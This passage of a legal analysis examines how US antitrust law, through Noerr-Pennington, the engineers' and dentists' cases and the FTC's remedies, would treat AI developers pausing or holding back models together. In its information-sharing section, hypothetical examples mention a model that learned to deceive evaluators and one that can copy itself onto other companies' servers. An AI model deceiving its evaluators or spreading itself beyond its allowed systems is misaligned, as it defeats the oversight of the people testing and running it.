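How a pause ends may be better evidence of its motive than how it begins. A company that restarts once it has repaired its model appears to have paused for safety. If it finishes its repairs but waits for its rivals to restart, the FTC could argue that it was protecting its market position. Different restart dates would therefore help the developers, as would internal test results from before any rival paused.

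### Asking the government for a pause

Rival developers may jointly ask the government to make all of them pause. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects such requests from antitrust liability. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that competitors could jointly seek government action even if they hoped it would damage their rivals. In *Pennington* (1965), it applied the same principle to large coal companies and a miners' union that had lobbied the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage that smaller mines would struggle to pay.

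Noerr-Pennington protects companies that ask the government for a restriction, and any restriction the government then imposes is its own act. The protection does not cover a restriction that companies impose themselves to pressure the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., together refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The FTC challenged the boycott under Section 5, and the Supreme Court held that Noerr-Pennington did not protect it, because the lawyers had gone beyond asking for a change in the law and had cut off their services to get it. The FTC took the same view of the lubricant importers who stopped supplying Puerto Rico.

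Alder and Birch can therefore ask Congress together for a mandatory pause, but they cannot agree to stop training until Congress passes one. The addressee is not the only thing that matters, as these four statements show:

- "Congress should require every developer to stop at this level of capability." This is a request for a law, and the doctrine protects it.
- "We will stop at this level if Birch does." This is an offer to a competitor, even if Alder makes it in testimony to Congress.
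- "We and Birch will release nothing until Congress acts." This announces a boycott.
- "We have stopped because our model failed a test." This reports Alder's own decision, so it does not need the doctrine's protection.

Developers also cannot count on protection when they write private safety standards in the hope that governments will adopt them. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private standards body's meeting with new members, who voted to keep competing plastic conduit out of the body's electrical code. Many state and local governments routinely adopted the code as law, but the Supreme Court still refused to treat the vote as lobbying. An audited release condition could also go unprotected if the developers controlled the standard and used it to exclude a rival.

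The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects both the July statement by AI company employees and a request for an exemption from antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". But the doctrine's exception for sham petitions covers companies that abuse the petitioning process and do not care about the result. It would not apply to companies that genuinely wanted the exemption, even for selfish reasons.

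The Supreme Court noted in *Pennington* that a judge may still admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of other conduct. If the developers later made a private agreement, a plaintiff could use the July statement to help explain why they made it.

### The September exchange

Whether Amodei's essay of September 12 led to an agreement depends partly on how his rivals answered it. Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, quotes two of the replies. Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk wrote only, "Dario is right."

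The subscribers who sued the companies six days later regard this as an agreement. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they accuse the companies of "publicly agreeing" to slow down together. Several facts help them:

- Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and did not only ask for legislation.
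- The people who replied lead or help to lead the companies that would have to slow down.
- Each company would lose less by slowing down if the others did so too.
- Altman matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, which would make it easier for the companies to check on one another.

The subscribers could also cite *Interstate Circuit*, where the distributors accepted a proposal by acting on it. The subscribers sued in California, where federal courts follow the Ninth Circuit. In 1990 that court allowed a price-fixing case against oil companies to continue partly because of their public price announcements, and the FTC cited that decision in *Valassis*. So the AI companies cannot win simply by pointing out that they spoke in public.

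The companies' stronger argument is that nobody promised to slow down by any particular amount. To "agree with" Amodei can mean sharing his opinion. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* knew what ticket price to require, but Musk could not have worked out from Amodei's essay which model SpaceXAI should delay or for how long. Nor could Amodei have accused Musk of breaking a promise. Altman wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption, but the rest of his sentence, which Huamani quotes, is about starting "the work of providing this confidence". That sounds more like inspections than delayed models.

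The subscribers also need facts that suggest an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint cannot survive on parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy. OpenAI cited its own safety concerns when it halted a rollout in late September, though the halt might look like the start of a joint slowdown. The promises about evaluators come closest to an agreement, since Altman expressly matched what Anthropic had offered, but a promise to admit evaluators does not reduce output.

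The FTC could avoid having to prove an agreement by calling Amodei's essay an invitation to collude. Amodei told rivals what kind of arrangement he wanted, and the FTC says an invitation can be illegal even if its terms are imprecise. The agency could also argue that the replies made the invitation more dangerous, because each company learned that the others were receptive.

Amodei's best answer is that he did not offer the arrangement on his own authority. He wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, and he suggested a waiver for safety talks. Anthropic also made its promise about evaluators unconditionally, whereas Schultz and Shoen threatened to cut prices again if their rivals did not respond. A long public essay about the dangers of AI also has readers other than competitors. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine would protect the request for a waiver, but not a separate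 proposal to rivals in the same essay.

The invitation theory is therefore possible but weak for the September essay. It is stronger for Anthropic's June statement, which made a pause depend on what other developers did. However, no rival could have accepted before verification systems existed.

There is also little parallel conduct to challenge, because expressing similar opinions is not the same as restricting output in similar ways. If several developers did delay their models, the FTC would have to address *Ethyl*. The agency would probably cite the September exchange as evidence of purpose, while each developer would point to its own test results.

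### Sharing safety results and release dates

Developers also share information privately. Felstead notes that the members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but that few details of how it works are public. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise. Felstead thinks developers could avoid repeating one another's mistakes by sharing information about incidents, near misses and testing methods.

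An arrangement to exchange information is itself an agreement, so Section 1 can apply even if nobody promises to hold back a model. But courts usually judge such arrangements under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging information can make a market work better. Exchanging information can also help competitors coordinate, particularly when there are few of them and the information is current, detailed and secret.

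A rival can use test results and release dates in different ways. If Alder tells Birch that a certain training method taught its model to deceive evaluators, Birch can look for the same fault in its own model. If Alder says its next model will come out in June rather than March, Birch learns mainly that it has three more months before it faces new competition, and it can then delay its own model without any agreement. U-Haul gave Budget a similar advantage when it revealed that it would not undercut a price rise.

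Secrecy normally makes such an exchange look worse, but developers sometimes have a good reason for it. A detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network could help criminals do the same, so Alder can reasonably send it to Birch's security team without publishing it. Alder would find it much harder to explain telling Birch's sales department about its own launch schedule.

Messages that both warn of a danger and reveal a company's release plans are harder to judge. Suppose Alder tells Birch, "Our new model can copy itself onto other companies' servers, and we need until June to fix it." Birch urgently needs to know about the copying if its own model might do the same. The date might help Birch judge how serious the fault is, but it also reveals Alder's timetable. Alder would be safer leaving out the date, or sending the technical findings through an outside evaluator that removed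 it. But an evaluator embedded in both companies would know both release schedules, and if it passed them on, the FTC could treat it as a channel for collusion.

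## Safety as a justification for withholding a product

Rival developers who agreed to hold back their models would almost certainly say they did it for safety. Courts would probably reject this defense if it amounted to saying that competition in AI had become too dangerous. The developers would have a better chance if they could show that a shared safety standard helped competition work, because courts have often tolerated such standards. They could make either argument only under the rule of reason, since the per se rule excludes justifications.

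### The defense as an argument

Suppose the FTC challenges an agreement between Alder and Birch not to release certain models. The two companies might argue as follows:

1. Releasing the models without the agreed controls would cause serious harm.
2. Preventing that harm is a benefit that antitrust law may count.
3. No milder measure would prevent it.
4. The agreement restricts competition no more than necessary.

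A court would then weigh the benefit against the loss of competition. If it counted preventing a catastrophe as a benefit, the developers would probably win, since delaying a product by a few months is minor by comparison. The FTC would therefore concentrate on the second premise.

### Whether release would cause serious harm

The FTC could object that the harm has not happened, since Alder cannot point to victims of a model it never released. A company whose current models sell well may also profit if everyone's next models are delayed, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

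Alder and Birch could reply with test results. If outside biologists had watched Alder's model guide a novice through the difficult steps of making a pathogen, a judge would not have to rely on a forecast alone. But evidence about one model would not show that every new model was dangerous.

The FTC could also argue that the agreement would not prevent the harm, because a developer outside it might release an equally dangerous model. In a passage that Felstead quotes, Anthropic acknowledged a version of this problem, warning that a slowdown might leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up". Alder and Birch could answer that even a short delay gives governments and hospitals time to prepare, but they would need evidence of how far behind the outsiders were.

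Proving the danger might not be enough, however. In the leading case on the second premise, the courts saw no need to decide whether the danger was real.

### The engineers' ban on competitive bids

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers adopted an ethical rule against competitive bidding, which barred engineers from giving a client price information that would let the client compare them before choosing one. The client had to choose on background and reputation, and only then discuss the fee. If a client insisted on a price first, the engineer had to withdraw.

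The federal government sued the Society in 1972 under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The Society admitted the essential facts but argued that its rule protected the public. It said that engineers who had to bid against one another would cut the expensive testing and calculation that good design requires, and that clients who hired the lowest bidder regardless of skill would endanger public health and safety. The danger was plausible because consulting engineers work on bridges, airports and factories.

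The trial court ruled for the government without deciding whether competition had ever led to bad engineering. The Society appealed, but in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the trial court did not need to decide that question.

The Court held that the rule of reason covers only an agreement's effect on competition, not whether competition is good for the public. Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition improves quality and safety as well as price. Courts may not reconsider that assumption, even if it is sometimes wrong. The Society's defense depended on competition being harmful, so the Court called it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

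The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, and exempting all such products "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that wants protection from competition has to ask Congress, which has partly exempted farm cooperatives and insurers, among others.

The usual argument for a joint AI pause has the same structure as the engineers' defense. Developers say that competition pushes them to skimp on safety, and that they can resist only if their rivals slow down too. Felstead considers the engineers' case a serious obstacle even for developers who avoid the per se rule.

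The Court was less united than its language suggests, since only five justices joined the part of the opinion on the rule of reason. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the Society had broken the law, but saw no need to decide whether the rule of reason, as applied to professions, "ever could take account of benefits other than increased competition". He gave the example of a medical association's minimum standards for certification, which the profession may need even though they may reduce the number of doctors.

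### The dentists' refusal to send X-rays

Eight years later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a Section 5 case. The dispute began when dental insurers tried to control costs by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment. They asked dentists to send X-rays with their claims. Clerks screened the claims and passed doubtful ones to licensed dentists, who could recommend that the insurer pay for a cheaper treatment.

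Many Indiana dentists saw this as a threat to their independence and their income. "The name of the game is money," one of their leaders said in 1974. The state dental association persuaded many of its members to withhold X-rays, but became less enthusiastic when it began to fear an antitrust case. In 1976 some dentists founded the Indiana Federation of Dentists to keep withholding them. The Federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two thirds of the dentists around Lafayette.

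The FTC charged the Federation under Section 5 in 1978 and ordered it to stop in 1983. Because the FTC had relied only on a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the Supreme Court judged the case by Sherman Act standards. The engineers' case would therefore apply if the FTC challenged a signed pause on the same basis.

The Court used the rule of reason and still found the case easy, because the dentists had agreed to withhold a service their customers wanted and nothing about the agreement helped competition. The FTC did not have to define a market or show that anyone had paid more, because it had proved that insurers around Anderson and Lafayette could not get the X-rays. If developers had already withheld models that customers wanted, the FTC could likewise rely on that fact instead of a long market study.

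The Federation argued that it was protecting quality of care, because X-rays alone are a poor basis for diagnosis and insurers that relied on them might refuse to pay for treatment that a patient needed. The Court rejected this argument on both the law and the facts. Legally, the dentists were repeating the engineers' argument, because they were claiming that customers with the information they wanted would make dangerous choices.

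The Federation's only evidence was expert opinion. Its experts testified that X-rays are generally not enough for a diagnosis, and the FTC's experts testified that they can be useful. The Federation did not identify any patient whom an insurer's review had harmed, or any review that had reached the wrong medical conclusion. The insurers' clerks also had no authority to reject a claim because of an X-ray, and only a licensed dentist could recommend doing so.

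Better evidence would probably not have saved the Federation. Even if it had found fifty patients who lost teeth because an insurer misread their X-rays, the Court would still have considered this kind of justification legally inadmissible. But the Court also said that the FTC would win on the evidence "even if concern for the quality of patient care could under some circumstances" justify such a restraint, without saying what those circumstances might be. Developers with a detailed record of failed tests could ask a court to consider the question, but the Court's passing remark would give them only weak support.

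The Federation also argued that Indiana itself had a policy against the insurers' practice. The FTC found no such policy, and the Court added that one would not have helped the Federation. Competitors may not collude even to stop something unlawful, and a state's policy protects them only if the state actively supervises what they do. So Alder and Birch could not justify a joint pause by saying that a release would break a state's AI safety law. The FTC can also investigate a private agreement that a state supports, as it did with the Clean Truck Partnership, an emissions deal between truck makers and California.

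### Safety standards and better-informed customers

Developers could try to satisfy the second premise by arguing that their agreement helps competition. In a footnote to the engineers' case, the Court noted that judges had upheld safety-related limits on how companies market a product, provided the limits had no anticompetitive effect and served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or avoiding product liability.

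*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) is more useful to developers. In that case, steel manufacturers packed a meeting to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. The Supreme Court acknowledged that a product standard is implicitly "an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". But it said that private safety standards can significantly help competition if they rest on "objective expert judgments" and members with a financial interest cannot bias the process. For this reason, most lower courts have applied the rule of reason to such standards.

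In 1980 there was scientific reason to fear that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and the jury found that Allied Tube, one of the steel manufacturers, had acted at least partly on a genuine belief that the plastic was unsafe. But Allied Tube and its allies had recruited 230 people to vote, few of whom had the technical documents needed to follow the meeting, and had won by 394 votes to 390. The jury decided that the company had subverted the process and could have expressed its opposition in a less restrictive way. It found Allied Tube liable for $3.8 million, which was then tripled by law. By 1987 the code allowed plastic conduit in all buildings.

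A developer's honest fear would not excuse a rigged evaluation. *Allied Tube* is a limited precedent even for a fair one, because the Supreme Court decided only whether the antitrust immunity for lobbying protected the company, not when a safety standard is lawful. The Court also observed that competitors who enforce a standard together face stricter scrutiny than those who merely agree on one. Developers who promise one another not to sell any model that fails a test go beyond agreeing on the test, so they could face that stricter scrutiny.

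Developers could also argue from *California Dental*. The dental association in that case discouraged advertisements that claimed high quality, and it required so much detail about discounts that advertising a general discount was impractical. Five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices thought these limits might plausibly help competition. Patients find it hard to judge a dentist's work, so misleading claims could lead them to choose the wrong dentist. The majority cited the economist George Akerlof, who showed how dishonest sellers can drive honest ones out of a market where buyers cannot judge quality.

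Buyers of AI models have a similar problem. A hospital cannot easily tell which developer's safety claims are true, so it has little reason to pay extra for a safer model, and a developer that spends three months on testing loses sales to one that does not. A test that customers trusted would let developers compete on safety. This argument fits the engineers' case because it relies on competition to make products safer.

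But it only justifies telling customers how a model performed. The majority in *California Dental* stressed that the relevant output was dental care, not advertising, and the association's rules did not stop anyone from treating patients. An agreement not to release a model limits the product itself. Even on advertising, four justices would have ruled for the FTC, because the association had made almost no effort to separate true claims from false ones.

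A court might consider the developers' safety justification under the rule of reason. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the legal think tank LawAI, notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes applied the rule of reason to professional rules that would otherwise be illegal per se. AI companies are not a profession, though a professional body could write a code for the engineers who work at them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, has urged the FTC and the Justice Department to say that they will ordinarily apply the rule of reason to companies that coordinate on AI standards and safety testing. Even under that rule, a judge could refuse to count a benefit that had nothing to do with competition.

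### Whether frontier AI is different in kind

Felstead suggests there may be merit in treating frontier AI as "different in kind" from the products in earlier cases. The possible harms are catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause if an evaluation triggers it and outsiders monitor it.

The Supreme Court's confidence in competition makes most sense when the buyer bears the risk. A patient who fears bad treatment can change dentists or insurers, which gives both a reason to be careful. But the victims of a pathogen engineered with an AI model's help cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer model, and the developer's customers might prefer the dangerous one if it were better at everything else.

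The engineers made this argument too, and the Court still refused them an exception. A collapsing bridge can kill people who did not hire the engineer, and cars, which the Court also mentioned, kill pedestrians. A developer could respond that the harm from AI is on a different scale. A court can make an engineering firm pay for a collapsed bridge, and other engineers can learn from the collapse. A pandemic could cost far more than any AI company could pay, and the world might not get a second chance. This is a good reason to treat AI differently, but the Court left judges little room to act on it.

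The opposite view is that antitrust agencies should not weigh such benefits at all. An unnamed expert took this position in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists published on November 17. The expert objected to letting agencies "offset competitive harm with non-competition benefits", for these reasons:

- The engineers' case arguably forbids it.
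- The agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to do it.
- Once they accepted one outside benefit, they might have to consider many others.

If the FTC excused AI developers because they were preventing a catastrophe, oil companies might ask to jointly cut production to slow climate change. FTC lawyers are also poorly placed to estimate how likely a model is to start a pandemic. The expert still wanted the agencies to issue guidance on AI safety cooperation.

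Others in the survey thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. One of them warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

The opposite view is closer to current law. Lower courts cannot overrule the engineers' case, so a judge who sympathised with the developers would have to distinguish it. Felstead also thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. The difference in kind is a stronger argument for asking Congress to change the law.

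### Whether a milder measure would do

The FTC could list several measures that restrict competition less than a joint pause:

- Alder holds back its own dangerous model.
- Alder releases the model only to vetted customers, or blocks its most dangerous abilities.
- Alder warns Birch about the danger, and Birch makes its own decision.
- Both companies publish the results of a common test.
- The companies ask the government to require a pause.

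The developers would answer that acting alone does not work. Felstead describes a collective action problem, in which each company believes it is more careful than its rivals and so decides to keep going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Legislation could solve the problem, but it may come too late.

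This answer supports the third premise but weakens the second. Alder says it needs Birch's promise because it can't be careful while Birch competes with it. The more convincingly Alder shows that only an agreement will work, the more clearly it blames competition for the danger. The engineers made the same argument about bidding.

Alder and Birch could avoid this problem if they needed to act together for a reason other than competitive pressure. Suppose their models share a flaw, and releasing either one would show criminals how to attack the other. A short joint delay would let both companies repair the flaw first. Neither could ensure this by delaying alone, even if it did not care about losing customers.

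### Whether the agreement goes further than necessary

Developers could lose on the fourth premise even if a court was willing to count safety. Justice Blackmun was open to counting quality as a benefit, but he thought the engineers' rule was "grossly overbroad". The Society said engineers should not bid before they understood a project, but its rule stopped a client from consulting several engineers at once even if the client had given each of them complete information. The Court left the Society free to seek permission for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

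An open-ended halt would be overbroad in the same way, because it would also stop work on harmless models. The developers could reply that they cannot always tell in advance which models will be dangerous. This is a fair point about training, since a dangerous ability may appear unexpectedly, but it is a weaker reason to delay a finished model that has passed its tests.

### Which precedents fit the four forms of restraint

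Labs that pause in parallel, each by its own decision, hardly need the safety defense. In the engineers' case, the Court said that a seller may decide independently not to quote a price until it understands the job, and that antitrust law does not reach such individual decisions. A developer that decides independently to finish its safety work before a release is in much the same position.

A public offer to pause is closer to the engineers' rule. By making its restraint depend on Birch's, Alder suggests it would accept the danger as long as Birch kept competing. The standards cases do not help Alder much, because it has proposed a halt and not a test that customers could use.

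A signed pause closely resembles the dentists' refusal. In both, competitors agree to withhold something customers want and say that customers or the public will be better off without it. Good evidence of danger would make the developers' case factually different from the dentists', but it would not remove the legal objection.

An agreement to release only models that pass an audit is the only form of joint pause with a substantial link to the standards cases. The link is strongest if independent experts set the test, the same test applies to every developer, and rivals outside the agreement can submit their models. It is weaker if the founding companies can change the test after seeing whose models would fail. Felstead has raised the possibility that a shared auditor could act as a standard-setting body. Even then, the developers would have to defend their promise not to sell a model that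 fails.

### A 90-day hold and an open-ended halt

Compare two agreements between Alder and Birch:

- **The hold.** An independent laboratory tests each new model to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. A model that fails stays off the market for 90 days while its developer repairs it. Models that pass go on sale, and existing models stay available.
- **The halt.** Both companies stop training and releasing new models until they agree that AI has become safe enough.

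Under the hold, Alder's model has failed the test, so Alder can show a court what the model did and call the laboratory's experts as witnesses. That would be better evidence than the dentists had, though the FTC could still question whether a failed test means a real attack is likely. Under the halt, the companies have to defend a forecast about models that do not exist yet.

On Felstead's view, a court might count the deaths that each agreement prevents. This would help justify the hold, which has a monitor and a trigger, but it might do more to justify the halt, because stopping all new models could prevent more kinds of catastrophe. The court would then need a way to stop developers from citing ever larger dangers to justify ever larger restraints. Felstead's proposal for new legislation includes such limits. Congress would permit only restrictions that companies could link to a specific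 risk, and the process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. Only the hold comes close to meeting those conditions.

On the opposite view, preventing deaths does not count in favor of either agreement. The hold could still benefit competition somewhat if customers trusted the laboratory's test and chose models partly on the results. The halt has no comparable benefit, since it gives customers no information and no new product. The hold is therefore easier to justify than the halt on both views, though on the second its benefit may be too small to excuse the delay.

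The hold's fixed 90-day length is also a problem. If Alder repairs its model in 20 days, the remaining 70 days only protect Birch from competition. If Alder has not repaired it after 90 days, the agreement lets a dangerous model go on sale, which makes the safety purpose less convincing. A better agreement would end the hold when the model passes a new test and use the 90th day as a deadline for outside review.

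The FTC would still ask why Alder needed to promise Birch anything, when Alder could announce its own policy of holding back any model that failed. The halt would almost certainly be illegal, whereas the hold has a respectable defense that is more likely to fail than succeed. Alder and Birch would have a much stronger case if they agreed only on the test and on publishing the results, and each decided for itself what to do with a model that failed. But each would then lose the assurance that the other would hold back too, which was the main reason for the agreement.

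## What the FTC can order, and why it cannot collect damages

If the FTC proved that a joint pause was an unfair method of competition, it could order the developers to end the pause and restrict their dealings with one another for years. It could not fine them for pausing or make them compensate their customers. The developers would have to pay only if they broke the order or if someone else sued them under a different law.

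### The payday loans and Section 13(b)

Until 2021 the FTC often recovered money through Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it go straight to a federal court for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The case that ended this practice concerned Scott Tucker, who controlled several payday loan companies whose websites misled borrowers about the terms. According to the ABA Journal's *Ruling in payday loan case, Supreme Court curbs ability of FTC*, someone who borrowed $300 and missed the fine print about automatic renewal could pay $975.

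The FTC sued Tucker for deception without first holding an administrative hearing. The trial court banned him from further violations and, relying on Section 13(b), ordered him to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement. Restitution returns what customers lost, and disgorgement takes away what the wrongdoer gained. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award.

In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not let the FTC obtain repayment for consumers. Justice Breyer noted that the section mentions a "permanent injunction" but not money, and that an injunction governs future conduct, whereas repayment deals with the past. Section 19, which Congress added two years later, allows courts to order redress for consumers, but only under certain conditions. Breyer reasoned that Congress would hardly have written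 those conditions if the FTC could already avoid them by using Section 13(b).

The FTC had argued that a court with the power to grant injunctions can normally order repayment too. It also pointed out that Congress had amended the Act in 1994 and 2006 without rejecting the lower-court rulings that agreed with the FTC. The Court answered that a statute can limit a judge's usual powers, and that Congress had not endorsed those rulings by leaving the relevant wording unchanged. It added that the FTC could ask Congress for stronger remedies if the remaining ones were too weak.

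Although Tucker's case was about deception, the Court's reading of Section 13(b) also applies to competition cases. *Supreme Court Limits FTC Authority to Obtain Disgorgement or Restitution*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that the FTC had often used Section 13(b) to seek money in antitrust cases. In 2015, for example, the drug maker Teva agreed to make $1.2 billion available to settle claims that its subsidiary Cephalon had paid rivals to delay cheaper versions of a sleep-disorder drug. A joint AI pause would also delay products, but the FTC could no longer ask a court for that kind of payment.

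### Why Section 19 does not help

Section 19 covers "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", the consumer protection half of Section 5, and does not mention unfair methods of competition. Even in a consumer case, the FTC must usually obtain a final cease-and-desist order and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

The FTC could try to relabel the pause as an unfair practice. It would then have to show that Alder and Birch had caused customers substantial injury, that the customers could not reasonably have avoided it, and that no benefits outweighed it. To get money, it would also have to prove dishonesty, and companies that published their agreement and their reasons for it would have a good defense against that charge.

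A developer that misled its customers would be at greater risk of having to pay refunds. Suppose Alder sells annual subscriptions by promising a new model in June, although it has privately agreed with Birch to hold the model back until December. The FTC could charge Alder with deception and eventually seek refunds under Section 19. That claim would rest on the false promise, so the FTC could bring it even if Alder had never spoken to Birch.

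### Bills to restore the FTC's power to recover money

Congress does not appear to have changed either provision since the *AMG* decision. Soon after the decision, the House passed a bill to restore the FTC's power, but it did not become law. In April 2026, six senators introduced another bill, the *Consumer Protection Remedies Act of 2026*. It would let courts order refunds, restitution and disgorgement for a violation of any law the FTC enforces, including the ban on unfair methods of competition. The sponsors say in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell-Led Bill Would Restore FTC Authority to Return Billions to Consumers* that they mean to cover anticompetitive conduct.

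The Senate bill would let the FTC seek money for conduct up to ten years old, in any case it filed after the bill became law. Developers who paused together in 2027 could therefore owe money under a statute Congress passed in 2029. The amount would be hard to calculate. Disgorgement would take the extra profit each developer made because its old models faced no new competition. A developer might show that the pause had cost it more than it gained.

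House members followed with a similar bill in July, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Menendez, Clarke Reintroduce Legislation to Restore FTC Authority to Return Money* (2026). In October Representative Kathy Castor proposed civil penalties for first-time violations of the FTC Act. *Schakowsky, Castor Introduce Legislation to Modernize FTC and Strengthen Consumer Protections* (2026) presents that bill mainly as a measure against companies that cheat consumers, so it may not be meant for competition cases.

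The idea has support from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee says refunds fell from more than $11 billion in the five years before the *AMG* decision to $2 billion in the five years after. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing in April, both FTC commissioners, Ferguson and Meador, asked Congress to restore the power. But most of the argument for restoring it is about fraud, and Congress could leave competition cases out.

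### What an order could contain

The FTC's basic remedy is still the cease-and-desist order. The agency can issue one even after a pause has ended, because Section 5 covers a company that "has been or is using" an unfair method of competition.

An order can also ban conduct that would be legal for anyone else. In *Jacob Siegel* (1946), the Supreme Court said that judges should leave the FTC's choice of remedy alone unless it has "no reasonable relation" to the unlawful practices. Lawyers call these wider conditions "fencing-in", because they keep a company well away from the original violation. An order against Alder and Birch might:

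- end their contract and forbid similar ones with any other developer;
- stop them from telling each other their training schedules and release dates;
- stop them from inviting other developers to pause;
- require them to keep records of their meetings and send the FTC regular reports on compliance.

The wording of such an order would matter a great deal for safety. Alder doesn't need to know Birch's release dates, but if the order banned all discussion of unreleased models, Alder's engineers might be afraid to warn Birch's about a dangerous flaw. The companies would want an exception for technical safety information, like the one for market research in U-Haul's order.

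The orders against U-Haul, Valassis and the lubricant importer each lasted 20 years. At the April hearing Senator Ted Cruz complained about "multi-decade orders" and called for reform, so future orders may be shorter. A 20-year order that suits today's AI models could get in the way of safety work on much later ones.

Law360's Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC's Meador Says Breakups Not So 'Extreme'* that Meador has also defended breaking up companies as a remedy in antitrust cases about their conduct. A breakup would make little sense for a pause, since Alder and Birch are already separate. The FTC might instead try to dissolve any joint body they had set up to run the pause.

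### Stopping a pause while the case runs

An FTC case can take years, so the agency might ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the agreement until the case ended. The *AMG* ruling left this power intact. Under Section 13(b), the judge considers how likely the FTC is to win the case and weighs the "equities", meaning the consequences of granting or refusing the injunction.

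Alder and Birch might find it easier to raise safety here than in their main defense. They could argue that customers would recover from waiting a few more months for a new model, but no later judgment could undo a catastrophe. The FTC could reasonably reply that suspending the contract would not release any model, because each company could still hold back its own. Judges in merger cases have also treated effective antitrust enforcement as the main public interest at stake, so the developers could not count on winning this argument.

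Timing could matter more, because Section 13(b) applies to a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of an FTC suit against the drug company Shire because the alleged misconduct had ended almost five years before the FTC sued. A 90-day hold might expire before the FTC had finished investigating it. The FTC could then use its own administrative process, but it would struggle to get an injunction without evidence that the companies were about to do the same thing again. The Senate bill would close this gap by adding the words "has violated".

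### Penalties for breaking an order

Developers who break a final order face civil penalties under Section 5(l), currently up to $53,088 per violation (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). Agencies normally raise such figures for inflation every January, but they did not in 2026. The Federal Maritime Commission (2026) explained in a June notice that it was keeping its own penalties at the 2025 level on guidance from the White House budget office.

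If a company simply goes on disobeying an order, the statute counts each day as a separate violation. Suppose the FTC has ordered Alder, Birch and Cedar to end a joint pause, and all three keep to it for another 30 days:

- 3 companies × 30 days = 90 violations
- 90 × $53,088 = $4,777,920

Each company would owe at most $1,592,640. A year of disobedience would cost the three companies about $58 million in total. These are small sums for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing power, and a judge could set the penalty lower.

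A developer still could not simply pay the penalty and keep violating the order. Section 5(l) also lets the court issue "mandatory injunctions" and other relief to enforce the order. A company that defied an injunction would be in contempt, and the judge could keep raising the fines until it obeyed. The FTC might also find more than one violation a day, for example if the companies broke a ban on exchanging release dates as well as the ban on the pause.

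An order binds only the companies it names and those acting with them. If the FTC had proceeded only against Alder and Birch, it could not collect a penalty from Cedar for joining a similar pause later and would have to bring a new case. Section 5 does let the FTC penalise outsiders who knowingly do what an earlier order condemned, but only if that order concerned an unfair or deceptive practice.

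### The Detroit car dealers

All of these measures stop companies from doing something. Customers might also want the FTC to make the developers go back to work. The FTC once tried something similar with car dealers in Detroit, who had agreed to shorten their showroom hours.

In the 1950s most Detroit car dealers stayed open until 9 p.m. on weekdays and also opened on Saturdays, for a total of 69 hours a week. Between 1959 and 1973 they agreed, in stages, to close on three weekday evenings and all day on Saturday. Detroit became the only US metropolitan area where almost every new car dealer was closed on Saturdays; eight of its 231 dealerships kept regular Saturday hours.

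Detroit car dealers found it hard to close early alone. When their association asked about Friday evenings, one dealer replied that it wanted to close but that a rival, Stark Hickey, refused. "If Stark Hickey will close, we will close," it wrote. *In the Matter of Detroit Auto Dealers Association, Inc., et al* (Oliver, 1989), the opinion the FTC's chairman wrote for the Commission, quotes the reply as evidence that dealers competed on hours. An AI developer that offers to pause if its rivals do gives the FTC much the same evidence of competition.

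The dealers had a more sympathetic motive than most cartels. Their sales staff wanted shorter hours, unions had gone on strike to get them, and some dealers who stayed open had suffered threats and vandalism. The dealers also said that President Nixon had asked businesses to cut their hours during the 1973 energy crisis. The FTC replied that Nixon had asked each business to act on its own, and that Congress had rejected a proposal to give retailers antitrust immunity for agreeing on hours. The FTC would probably give the same answer to developers who paused together because a president had called for caution.

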